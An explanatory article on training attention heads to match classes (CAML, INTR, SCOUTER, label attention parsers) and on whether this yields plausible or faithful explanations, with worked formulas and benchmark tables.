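# Supervising attention heads with class labels, and whether it makes attention interpretable

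## Attention heads, class labels and two tests of an explanation

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that assigns a numerical weight to each part of an input (a word in a sentence, a frame of audio, a region of an image) and then blends the parts in proportion to their weights. Each copy of the mechanism is called an attention head, and a network usually has many. BERT, a widely used language model, has 144. Because the weights correspond to visible parts of the input, they look like an explanation. If a classifier labels a film review negative and a head puts most of its weight on "tedious", a reader might conclude that "tedious" was the reason.

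But such a classifier has many heads, each head spreads some weight over the whole review, and ordinary training does not tie any head to a class such as "negative". Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which some heads linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they refer to, and in which researchers could remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. Attention patterns are often harder to interpret in deeper layers because the representations there are more abstract, according to the tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026).

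Several groups of researchers have therefore assigned heads to classes themselves, and some have also trained each head's attention weights using words, frames or regions labeled with its class. Whether this makes attention interpretable depends on whether an explanation is meant to match the evidence a person would give or to accurately describe what drove the model's prediction.

### How a head computes its weights

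Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Their formula for one head is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network represents each word as a list of numbers. The head multiplies that list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for the word. How well a query matches a key determines how much of the corresponding value the head takes in. Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key.

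Suppose a head applies one query to the three-word text "the film delights", with keys four numbers long. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 1, −1) for "the", (1, 1, 1, −1) for "film" and (1, 1, 1, 1) for "delights". Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives 0, 2 and 4. Dividing these by √4 gives the attention scores, 0, 1 and 2. The softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the three words' values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, the head's output is 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 3, or 2.24. Because the weights always sum to one, "delights" can gain weight only if the other two words lose some.

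In practice the values are longer lists, and several heads run side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, each producing 64 numbers per word. The network joined the eight outputs into a list of 512 numbers and multiplied it by another learned matrix. That multiplication mixes the heads before the rest of the network uses them, which is one reason no head ends up with its own class. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that different heads seemed to do different jobs, many related to sentence structure, and suggested that attention could also make models more interpretable.

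Text classification assigns one label to a whole text, while sequence labelling assigns a label to every element. Pîslar and Rei (2020), in *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees*, give the example "Good acts keep it from being a total rehash", from a collection of film reviews. The sentence as a whole is positive, while "Good" is positive, "total" and "rehash" are negative, and the other words are neutral. A sentence classifier needs only the sentence label, but the word labels show which words are evidence for each class, including classes other than the sentence's own.

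### Three ways to tie attention to a class

The mildest intervention gives each class its own query and trains the model only on the final labels. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, did this for the thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals attach to discharge summaries. Their model learns one vector u for each code, scores every position in the document against it, and applies a softmax to get that code's attention weights. The weighted sum of the document's contents is used to compute only that code's probability, so each attention map belongs to a known class by construction. But the training data do not mark where the evidence is in the document, so training produces whatever weights help predict the code.

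A penalty on the attention weights adds some control over their shape, still without labelled words. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) collects the weights in a matrix A with one row per attention map and adds ‖AAᵀ − I‖² to the training loss. This term is the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ measures how far two rows overlap, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. The penalty also pushes each diagonal entry towards one, a value it reaches only when the row puts all its weight on a single word. For example, the row (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0.5, while (1, 0, 0) gives 1. The rows become narrower and more distinct, but the penalty does not determine which row goes with which class or whether the chosen words are the right ones.

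Attention supervision proper needs labelled positions. It adds a loss that compares the scores or weights with a label mask, which has a one at each position labelled with the class and a zero elsewhere. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, write the total as

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

where y is the true label of the text, ŷ the predicted one, a the mask and â the attention weights. Their attention loss is binary cross-entropy, which takes the negative logarithm of the weight at each marked position and of one minus the weight at each unmarked one. With the mask (0, 0, 1) for "the film delights", the weights computed above give an average loss of about 0.26. Moving them to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 cuts it to 0.07. If the mask marked two words, a softmax head could never match it exactly, since the best it can do is put half its weight on each.

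Kamp and colleagues use masks of words that people highlighted, and the masks need not belong to separate heads. Pîslar and Rei instead assign one head to each word label and compare the heads' scores at each word with its label. For audio, *Improving Transformer-based End-to-End Speaker Diarization* (2023) describes masks, one per speaker, built from the record of who speaks when. Such labels cost money, so it matters whether they achieve more than a penalty. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares a penalty that makes the weights sparser, a target computed by a rule of thumb and a target from human annotation. All three brought attention closer to the evidence humans marked to some degree, though particular instructions to the annotators may have made classification worse.

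### Plausibility and faithfulness

"Closer to human evidence" is a claim about plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For attention, researchers usually measure plausibility against a rationale, the words a person highlighted as the reason for a label. The definition of faithfulness has changed little since 2020. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

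Neither property implies the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a separate text generator that learns from human explanations to justify a classifier's decisions. Its text resembles what people write but may not describe how the classifier decided. They also consider a judge who reads such a justification next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, a situation where a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome.

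Attention supervision runs a similar risk. The loss rewards weight on the words people chose, and contains no term for whether the prediction depends on those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, point to a likely reason why the two can separate: by the time a head weighs a word, earlier layers have mixed in content from its neighbours, so weight at the position of "delights" is not weight on that word alone. (How far attention explains predictions at all is a matter of dispute.)

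Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but implausible when a model relies on a quirk of its data. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) uses a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first. Words about animals and the outdoors are much more frequent in pairs where it does, and a simple model can predict the class well from the second sentence alone. Attention that faithfully reflected this shortcut would look wrong to anyone who did not know about the bias. In the study's own model, the raw weights were only loosely related to the words people had highlighted, and much of the weight fell on unimportant words. The weights were therefore not very plausible, but this does not show whether they were faithful.

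People therefore cannot test an explanation's faithfulness just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also hold that describing a design as "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. This applies to class-specific heads too. They want faithfulness graded by degree instead of judged yes or no, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere.

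### Measuring the two properties

The commonly used measures come from the ERASER benchmark, in which DeYoung and colleagues collected seven text datasets with human rationales. Three of these measures concern plausibility. Suppose a person marks "total rehash" as the evidence for the negative class and a model highlights "a total rehash". Precision, the share of the model's words that the person also marked, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the person's words that the model also highlighted, is 1. Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.80.

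IoU F1 computes the F1 score from matched spans instead of matched words. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words two spans share divided by the number they cover together, again 2/3 here, and the span counts as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5. The one extra word in this example doesn't prevent a match, but a model that highlighted "from being a total rehash" would get a ratio of 0.4 and no match.

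Both scores require a definite set of highlighted words, but attention weights are continuous. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice of a cut-off by combining precision and recall at every possible threshold. A high value means that the words people marked tend to rank above the others. The baseline varies by dataset, with random weights scoring 0.259 on ERASER's film reviews but only 0.014 on its long medical articles.

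Faithfulness is harder, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats their validation as an open problem. The two proxies in ERASER remove words and watch the probability of the class the model predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

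sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words only)

If the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, because they mean that the prediction depended on the highlighted words and that those words were nearly enough by themselves. Both scores range from −1 to 1. For continuous weights, DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by weight and average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Both scores are still used for large language models, for instance in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how deleting attention layers affects explanations.

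They applied the measures to several ways of scoring the words for the same trained classifier, including its attention weights and LIME. LIME makes altered copies of the input, records the classifier's predictions on them and fits a simple model to the results.

| Dataset | Word scores from | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
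| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agrees with people much better than LIME does, but removing the words LIME picks hurts the prediction more than removing the words attention picks. On the sentence pairs, LIME does better on every measure, and attention does worse than random on sufficiency. So the same method can do better on both properties, but both still need to be measured because a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

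The two removal tests can also give conflicting results, as Shanklin and colleagues show. Suppose another explanation of the 0.90 prediction highlights one strong phrase in a review that has several. The probability is 0.80 without that phrase and 0.88 with the phrase alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.10, far worse than for the earlier explanation, while sufficiency is 0.02, slightly better. Which explanation is more faithful depends on whether an explanation should include all the evidence or only enough to support the prediction.

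A more basic weakness is that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. Removing words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, and Kamp and colleagues note that these make models behave irregularly. A fall in probability may then reflect the broken sentence as well as the missing evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which a classifier learns the sentiment of single words and is then tested with the word replaced by a blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the classifier's sentiment training, so the output for it depends largely on the classifier's starting state and training settings.

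To fix this, they also trained the models on copies of the texts with most of the words removed. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but comprehensiveness changed a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best highlights found by random search scored 55.8 points on the ordinary models and 31.6 on the retrained ones. Such a large gap is a problem when comparing classifiers with and without supervised attention, because a difference in their scores may only reflect how they handle text with missing words. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) raises a related objection to the averaged scores. Their highest and lowest possible values vary from model to model, so a higher score for the supervised classifier would not by itself show that its attention is more faithful.

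## One attention map per class, trained only on the final labels

A discharge summary in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, runs to about 1,500 words and has about 16 diagnosis and procedure codes. A classifier that compresses the whole summary into one list of numbers has to fit the evidence for all 16 codes into it. Mullenbach and colleagues conjectured that the evidence for a code sits in short snippets that could be anywhere in the document and probably differ from code to code. Their model, CAML, therefore gives each code its own attention map, a design now called label-wise attention. According to *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), variants of this design are the most common approach to automated medical coding because they handle long documents efficiently.

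### From shared text to separate maps

CAML first computes a list of 50 numbers, hₙ, for each position n in the document, using a window of ten words. All codes share these lists. Each code i also has two learned vectors of its own, uᵢ and βᵢ, and a learned offset bᵢ:

αᵢ = softmax(Hᵀuᵢ)

vᵢ = Σₙ αᵢₙ hₙ

ŷᵢ = σ(βᵢ · vᵢ + bᵢ)

H is the table of all the hₙ. The first two lines are ordinary attention without the division by √dₖ. The query is uᵢ, the hₙ are both keys and values, and the result is one summary vector vᵢ for each code. The third line multiplies the summary by βᵢ and adds the offset to give a single number, the logit, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Each code has its own sigmoid, so several codes can be likely at once.

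Suppose a text has three positions, "pneumonia", "furosemide" (a drug often given for heart failure) and "discharged", with the lists (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). If the pneumonia code has u = (1, 0), its attention scores are 2, 0 and 0, and its weights are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If the heart failure code has u = (0, 1), its weight of 0.787 falls on "furosemide". The summary vectors are (1.57, 0.21) for pneumonia and (0.21, 1.57) for heart failure, although both are computed from the same three lists.

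Schrempf, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Paying Per-label Attention for Multi-label Extraction from Radiology Reports*, adapted the mechanism to sentences from head scan reports. They added one shared layer before the attention scores. For each sentence, their model classifies each of 31 findings and diagnoses as affirmed, denied, uncertain or not mentioned. The mechanism can be added to any network that produces a list of numbers for each word, so they could compare it with a single shared attention map on the same networks.

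### Accuracy on medical text

For CAML, the matched comparison is a similar network that uses max-pooling instead of attention. Max-pooling keeps the largest value that each number in hₙ takes anywhere in the document, so every code gets the same summary. *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) added label-wise attention to a coding model for Taiwanese hospitals. The model was built on PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical abstracts. The table gives micro-F1, the F1 score computed over all text-label pairs at once.

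| Task | Underlying network | Without a map per class | With a map per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,922 codes (Mullenbach and colleagues) | Convolutional | 0.419 | 0.539 |
| 50 commonest codes (Mullenbach and colleagues) | Convolutional | 0.625 | 0.614 |
| 31 radiology labels (Schrempf and colleagues) | Recurrent | 0.863 | 0.921 |
| 31 radiology labels (Schrempf and colleagues) | BioBERT | 0.899 | 0.928 |
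| 17,745 codes (Chen and colleagues) | PubMedBERT | 0.813 | 0.804 |

The large gain on the full set of codes disappears on the 50 most common. Mullenbach and colleagues suspect that the wide ten-word window, which they had tuned on the full set, makes the network too large for the smaller training set. In the radiology reports, rare labels gained most. Macro-F1, which counts every label equally, rose from 0.522 to 0.708 with the recurrent network. But Schrempf and colleagues had only 230 reports and no separate test set, so these scores come from the data they used for tuning. Some of the gain may also come from the separate final layers their per-label models have for each label. Chen and colleagues accepted slightly lower scores to get highlighted words, which they show for two codes.

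### What the final label can teach

In CAML, training can change a code's attention only through the code's probability. Write sₙ = βᵢ · hₙ for the support that position n gives the code, and s̄ for the average support under the current weights. The logit is then s̄ + bᵢ, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention score at position n is

(ŷᵢ − yᵢ) αᵢₙ (sₙ − s̄)

where yᵢ is 1 if the code belongs to the document and 0 if not. When the code is present, ŷᵢ − yᵢ is negative, so training raises the attention score of every position with above-average support and lowers the others. When the code is absent, it does the reverse. Nothing in the expression depends on whether the words state the diagnosis or merely tend to appear alongside it.

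Suppose a summary contains "heart failure" and "furosemide", each with support of 3 for the heart failure code. The logit is the same whether all the weight is on the first, all on the second, or split between them, so training on the label gives no reason to prefer one map over another. If many patients in other documents take furosemide for something else, training will reduce its support. Training on the final labels can therefore make a model ignore words that do not predict a code, but it cannot separate the evidence from another term that appears with it and predicts the code equally well.

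One of CAML's own examples looks like such a case. For the code "systolic heart failure, unspecified", its attention picked out a passage about leaking heart valves, which often accompany heart failure. A physician did not rate this passage as informative, but gave a rating of highly informative to a passage containing "pump systolic dysfunction", which a simple word-counting classifier had picked. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) similarly describes the highlights of DR-CAML, a variant that also learns from each code's written description, as word sequences correlated with the model's predictions.

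The physician rated snippets for 100 predicted codes. For each code, each of four methods extracted the four-word sequence it ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method had produced which snippet, and marked those that adequately explained the code, with the option of marking some as highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
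|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Word-counting classifier | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

One doctor rated CAML's snippets above those from the other two classifiers. Simple text matching did about as well, though it uses no classifier and so cannot show why any classifier made its prediction. The comparison slightly favours text matching, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the pairs of a document and a code where it found no match, about 12 per cent of the total. The ratings measure only how plausible the doctor found the snippets, so they don't test faithfulness. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) tests both plausibility and faithfulness for CAML and two later coding models, and also trains models on evidence passages that a large language model marked.

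Final labels can come close to marking the evidence if the training texts are simple enough. Schrempf and colleagues added 180 artificial sentences to the training data, such as "There is [label]" and "There is no [label]". Only the name of the finding can distinguish the labels in these templates, because the other words are the same for every label. In one real sentence, about a brain asymmetry that may be congenital or due to a haemorrhage, the model trained with the templates put the attention for each label on the right word and predicted both labels correctly. The same model trained without them missed "congenital". A model with a single shared map highlighted both words but predicted that the sentence mentioned neither condition, so attention to the right words does not guarantee a correct prediction.

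### One query per class for images

Image classifiers compute a list of numbers for each region of a picture, and these regions can take the place of words. *Query2Label* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a 14 by 14 grid of regions and learns a query for each class. The queries pass through a two-layer transformer decoder. In each layer, attention between the queries mixes information across classes, cross-attention then adds information from the image regions to each query, and a small network transforms the result. A final layer with separate weights for each class computes the probabilities. Unlike CAML's fixed vectors, the queries in the second layer already contain information about the particular image.

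Liu and colleagues tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. They measured mean average precision, which is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve for each class, averaged over the classes. With the same underlying network, it rose from 86.6 to 87.3 per cent, and with three networks pretrained on more images it rose by 0.8 or 0.9 points. The gain was largest for medium-sized objects (74.2 to 77.5), which they attribute to ordinary averaging over the whole image diluting an object's features. Their evidence on interpretability consists of example maps. For "person", three of the four attention heads concentrated on the shoulder, the neck and the head, and the fourth had no clear focus.

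Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, use a similar decoder, with six layers and eight heads, to distinguish bird species, car models and other similar-looking classes. Their model, INTR, was less accurate than a ResNet-50 image classifier on six of eight datasets. It trailed by 0.6 points on butterflies and by 12 points on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, where it scored 71.8 per cent against the ResNet-50's 83.8. On fish, INTR was 9.2 points better. The comparison is inexact because INTR started from a network with extra training in object detection. Replacing INTR's image encoder with a much larger one raised its CUB accuracy to 83.2 per cent, still just below the ResNet-50.

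### Whether INTR's maps are faithful

Paul and colleagues claim more than plausibility. They argue that INTR's design makes its attention weights a faithful interpretation of the prediction, and their argument rests on the final layer. CAML and Query2Label have a separate final vector for each class, so two classes could have identical maps and still get different probabilities. INTR compares every class's summary with the same vector w. For a single cross-attention step, the logit of class i becomes

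Σₙ αᵢₙ sₙ

where sₙ measures how well the content of region n matches w and is the same for all classes. Only the weights αᵢₙ differ between classes, so the correct class can win only if its map differs from the others. When Paul and colleagues gave each class its own final vector instead, the maps looked less distinct and less consistent, though they show this for only one species and judge it by eye.

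But a map can be distinct without being faithful. Suppose three regions have s values of 4, 1 and 0. A class with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 gets a logit of 2.1 and beats a class with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gets 1.1. The winner's map puts 40 per cent of its weight on the third region, which contributed nothing. INTR's published maps show the weights without the s values. A class only needs a higher total than its rivals to win, so it doesn't have to put its weight on regions with high values, contrary to what Paul and colleagues reason.

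The derivation also covers a simpler network than the one they trained. In the full decoder, residual connections add each layer's output to the query it received, so content from the first five layers can reach the final comparison without passing through the sixth layer's attention map, the one they display.

The experiments on INTR do not close this gap. One uses insertion and deletion, the image counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Insertion adds the highest-ranked parts of an image first and tracks how fast a classifier's confidence rises, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes those parts first, so a lower score is better. On 3,582 bird images, INTR's maps scored 0.786 for insertion and 0.01 for deletion, against 0.61 and 0.31 for Grad-CAM, a standard method that makes heat maps from a trained classifier's gradients. However, the confidence scores came from the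 ResNet-50, not INTR. The result shows that INTR's maps find regions that matter to a different network, which is some evidence that the regions are informative about the species but does not show what INTR itself used.

In another test, Paul and colleagues edited ten images from each of three bird species, for instance recolouring the wings and tail of a scarlet tanager to resemble a summer tanager. INTR's prediction changed for 29 of the 30 images, which shows that its own predictions depend on the markings. But the researchers chose the edits using a bird guide, not the attention maps, and did not make comparable edits to regions with little attention.

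They also showed the maps for 20 images to seven people, who listed the bird features that the heads seemed to pick out. By majority vote, the group identified 74.7 per cent of the features from INTR's maps and 42.2 per cent from those of ProtoPFormer, another model designed to be interpretable. That is a good result for plausibility. Paul and colleagues also predict that altering a trained INTR's attention weights would noticeably change its output. Altering the weights would be the direct test of their claim, but the experiments they report alter images instead. *Prompt-CAM* later applied class-specific inputs to pre-trained vision transformers, again to find the traits that distinguish similar species.

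### Computing the class's confidence from its map

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, remove the route around the map. Their model updates each class's query three times, but the logit depends on the result only through the final map:

logitᵢ = Σₙ aᵢₙ mₙ

Here mₙ is the sum of the features at region n. It is never negative and is the same for all classes, so a class can get a high logit only if it has high weights somewhere. A sigmoid sets each weight aᵢₙ separately between 0 and 1, so the weights in a map need not sum to one and can all be close to zero.

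That freedom allows a penalty on the size of the map. The training loss includes the term λ Σᵢ Σₙ aᵢₙ, the sum of all the attention weights multiplied by a constant λ. With a softmax, this sum would never change. The penalty also discourages the wasted attention in the INTR example, since weight on a region where mₙ is zero adds to the loss without helping any class. It does not specify which regions a map should keep.

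A second version of the model reverses the sign of the logit, so the correct class should have an empty map and every other map should put weight on evidence against its class. In a picture of a handwritten 7, for example, the map for "1" marks the horizontal stroke.

On 100 classes of labelled photographs from ImageNet, the ordinary version of SCOUTER stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of a standard final layer for three sizes of network. On 100 bird species, it was 1.8 to 3.8 points less accurate. Training became unstable above 100 classes, possibly because it gets harder to find features that all images of one class share and no other class has. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) develops the same design further.

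Li and colleagues tested the maps by measuring how much of each map's weight fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, a coarse test of plausibility. They also measured insertion and deletion.

| Explanation | Map size | Share inside the box | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.156 | 0.849 | 0.751 | 0.175 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.072 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.142 |
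| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.048 | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.271 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.502 |

SCOUTER does better than Grad-CAM on both properties, but Grad-CAM was explaining the standard classifier, so part of the difference may come from how the two classifiers react to missing pixels. The three SCOUTER rows can be compared more closely. Raising λ from 3 to 10 moved the maps further inside the boxes but nearly doubled the deletion score, so plausibility improved while one measure of faithfulness got worse. This is possibly because a very small map leaves most of the image with weights near zero, and the order of those weights is a poor guide to what to remove next. In the version with reversed signs, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the deletion score from 0.197 to 0.733, while the share inside the box hardly changed.

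## Whether heads match classes when nothing forces them to

CAML, INTR and SCOUTER connect each attention map to one class's output, so the map's class is known in advance. A network could instead have as many heads as classes and let every class use every head. If each head then matched a different class, designers would need neither the fixed connections nor labelled positions.

In *Rethinking Self-Attention*, Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2019) built such a network for parsing. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases and gives each one a syntactic category. In their example "Select the person driving", "the person" is a noun phrase.

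### The Label Attention Layer

The parser first runs the sentence through three ordinary attention layers, in which every word has its own query. On top of these sits the Label Attention Layer, where each head i has a single learned query qᵢ for the whole sentence:

aᵢ = softmax(qᵢKᵢ / √dₖ)

cᵢ = aᵢVᵢ

Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the head's own keys and values. For a ten-word sentence, an ordinary head produces a 10 by 10 table of attention weights, while a label attention head produces ten weights, aᵢ, and one summary of the sentence, cᵢ.

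So far this resembles CAML, but the two differ in what they do with the summaries. An ordinary attention layer mixes its heads' outputs and has one residual connection for the result. The Label Attention Layer has a separate residual connection for each head. It adds cᵢ to every word's vector, shrinks and normalises the result, and places it next to the other heads' results without mixing them. With 112 heads, a word's new vector has 112 segments, each from a known head.

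The parser represents a phrase by the differences between word vectors at its two ends, so a phrase's vector also has one segment per head. Mrini and colleagues normalise and average the numbers in each segment to get that head's contribution to the phrase.

Nothing in this design ties a head to a category. A small network computes a score for every category from all 112 segments together, and the training loss only compares the parser's output with the correct analysis of the sentence. The English model has 112 heads and the data have 112 syntactic categories, but Mrini and colleagues call this an experimental choice and say they did not design the model for a one-to-one match. For Chinese they used 64 heads, although the data have many more categories. They also added no penalty for similarity between heads, because syntactic categories are related and they expected some overlap.

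### What the 112 heads learned

For each phrase in the English test set, Mrini and colleagues recorded which head contributed most.

| Predicted category | Top-contributing heads, with the share of phrases each one leads |
|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 35 (44.9%), 47 (13.0%), 0 (7.3%) |
| Verb phrase | 31 (61.1%), 111 (13.2%), 71 (7.5%) |
| Sentence | 52 (48.6%), 31 (22.8%), 35 (6.9%), 111 (5.2%) |
| Prepositional phrase | 35 (29.6%), 31 (26.7%), 111 (10.3%), 47 (9.4%) |

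Noun phrases and verb phrases have no leading heads in common, so the heads did learn to distinguish the two. Head 52 comes closest to being specific to one category, since 64.7 per cent of the phrases it leads are sentences, but it leads fewer than half of all sentences. No head is specific to prepositional phrases.

Mrini and colleagues attribute this overlap to grammar, since a sentence typically consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and either can contain a prepositional phrase. That is plausible, but the counts would be similar if head 31 simply responded to verbs, which both sentences and verb phrases contain.

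The contributions also don't reliably show what a head attended to. The layer adds the same summary cᵢ to every word, and the phrase vector subtracts one word's vector from another's. If a number is 5 at one end of the phrase and 2 at the other, and the summary adds 1 to both, the difference is still 3. The summary doesn't cancel out completely, but only because the normalisation rescales each word's segment separately. A segment also carries the content of the words at the ends of the phrase, so head 35 can make a large contribution even if the words it weighted heavily mattered little.

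The parser's mistakes show how loosely the heads are linked to its predictions. Of 53 noun phrases that it misclassified, 36 (68 per cent) still had one of the "noun-phrase heads", 35 or 47, as the top contributor. Those two heads are the top contributors for only 57.9 per cent of the phrases it labels as noun phrases, so having one of them on top did not determine the prediction. Mrini and colleagues suggest that linking heads more strongly to labels, for instance through a loss function, might improve accuracy. They make the same argument from 193 misclassified sentences, 141 of which had one of the four sentence heads as the top contributor. This evidence is weaker because two of those four, heads 31 and 111, are also the top contributors for 74.3 per cent of verb phrases, so a sentence mistaken for a verb phrase would usually have one of them on top anyway.

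Mrini and colleagues also looked at which words the heads attended to. The parser labeled the headline "Fed Ready to Inject Big Funds" a noun phrase, though the correct label is sentence. Of the nine heads that contributed most, four focused on the noun "Funds" and only two on the main verb, "Inject". Mrini and colleagues saw similar patterns in other errors and suggest that forcing attention onto the relevant word might correct them, but they did not test this.

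### The cost of readable heads

Transformer layers normally end with a feed-forward layer, a small network that recombines all the numbers in each word's vector. This mixes the segments from different heads, so Mrini and colleagues had to remove it to read each head's contribution. They tested removing it with and without residual dropout, which randomly sets parts of each head's output to zero during training. They also replaced the layer's two main features with their ordinary equivalents. The F1 scores measure how well the predicted phrases and categories match the correct ones.

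| Version of the top layer | Residual dropout | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label attention | Yes | 96.34 |
| Label attention, no feed-forward layer | Yes | 96.33 |
| Label attention | No | 96.38 |
| Label attention, no feed-forward layer | No | 96.17 |
| A query for every word | No | 96.23 |
| Head outputs mixed by a matrix | No | 96.20 |
| Both changes (ordinary attention with 112 heads) | No | 96.18 |

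Removing the feed-forward layer lowered the parser's score by 0.01 points with dropout and 0.21 without it. Mrini and colleagues ran their remaining experiments without dropout, so they probably analysed the heads of the parser that scored 96.17. The 0.21-point loss is small, but it cancels the design's whole advantage over ordinary attention.

The advantage was small to begin with. The original parser had scored 96.33. The improvement was larger on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. The share of links that were correct and correctly labelled rose from 95.72 to 96.26 per cent, but the version with ordinary attention reached 96.17. On Chinese, F1 rose from 92.18 to 92.64 with far fewer heads than categories, so the improvement did not depend on having a head for each category.

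### Groups of labels and groups of heads

Other networks show a similar overlap. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) tested the ordinary heads of two language models on several phrase categories and concluded that these heads learn only part of the grammar.

In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied a small image transformer with four heads per layer. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then froze it and attached a new classifier to the 256 output numbers of its last attention layer. They silenced all but one of these numbers at a time to find which classes each number favoured. They assigned a class to a head if the head's 64 numbers favoured it at least twice as often as any other head's did.

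By this rule, the four heads had 23, 15, 15 and 21 classes, and the other 26 classes had no clear head. The classes were grouped partly by meaning. CIFAR-100 has 20 families of five related classes, and one head's 23 classes included two complete families. Random sets of 25 classes contained 0.015 complete families on average. In the previous layer, only 39 classes had a clear head, and 26 of those shared the same one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, no head dominated any class.

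The network was right 82 per cent of the time on classes with a clearly specialised head and 78 per cent on the rest, though the first group may simply contain easier classes. A head's specialisation rarely showed in its attention map. The specialised head's map resembled the picture more than the other heads' maps did in only a small fraction of the images examined.

In text, the division was even looser. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested the 12 heads in the last layer of a small BERT model on predicting hidden words and word pieces. Each head alone predicted an average of 3,507 different items correctly at least once. Without any overlap, the heads used individually would have covered 42,084 items, but they covered 13,243, so about three heads on average could predict each one. Used together, the heads predicted 23,188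 items, so at least 9,945 required several heads at once. The boundaries between heads also mattered little, since 64 output numbers picked at random from all the heads did about as well as the 64 from a single head.

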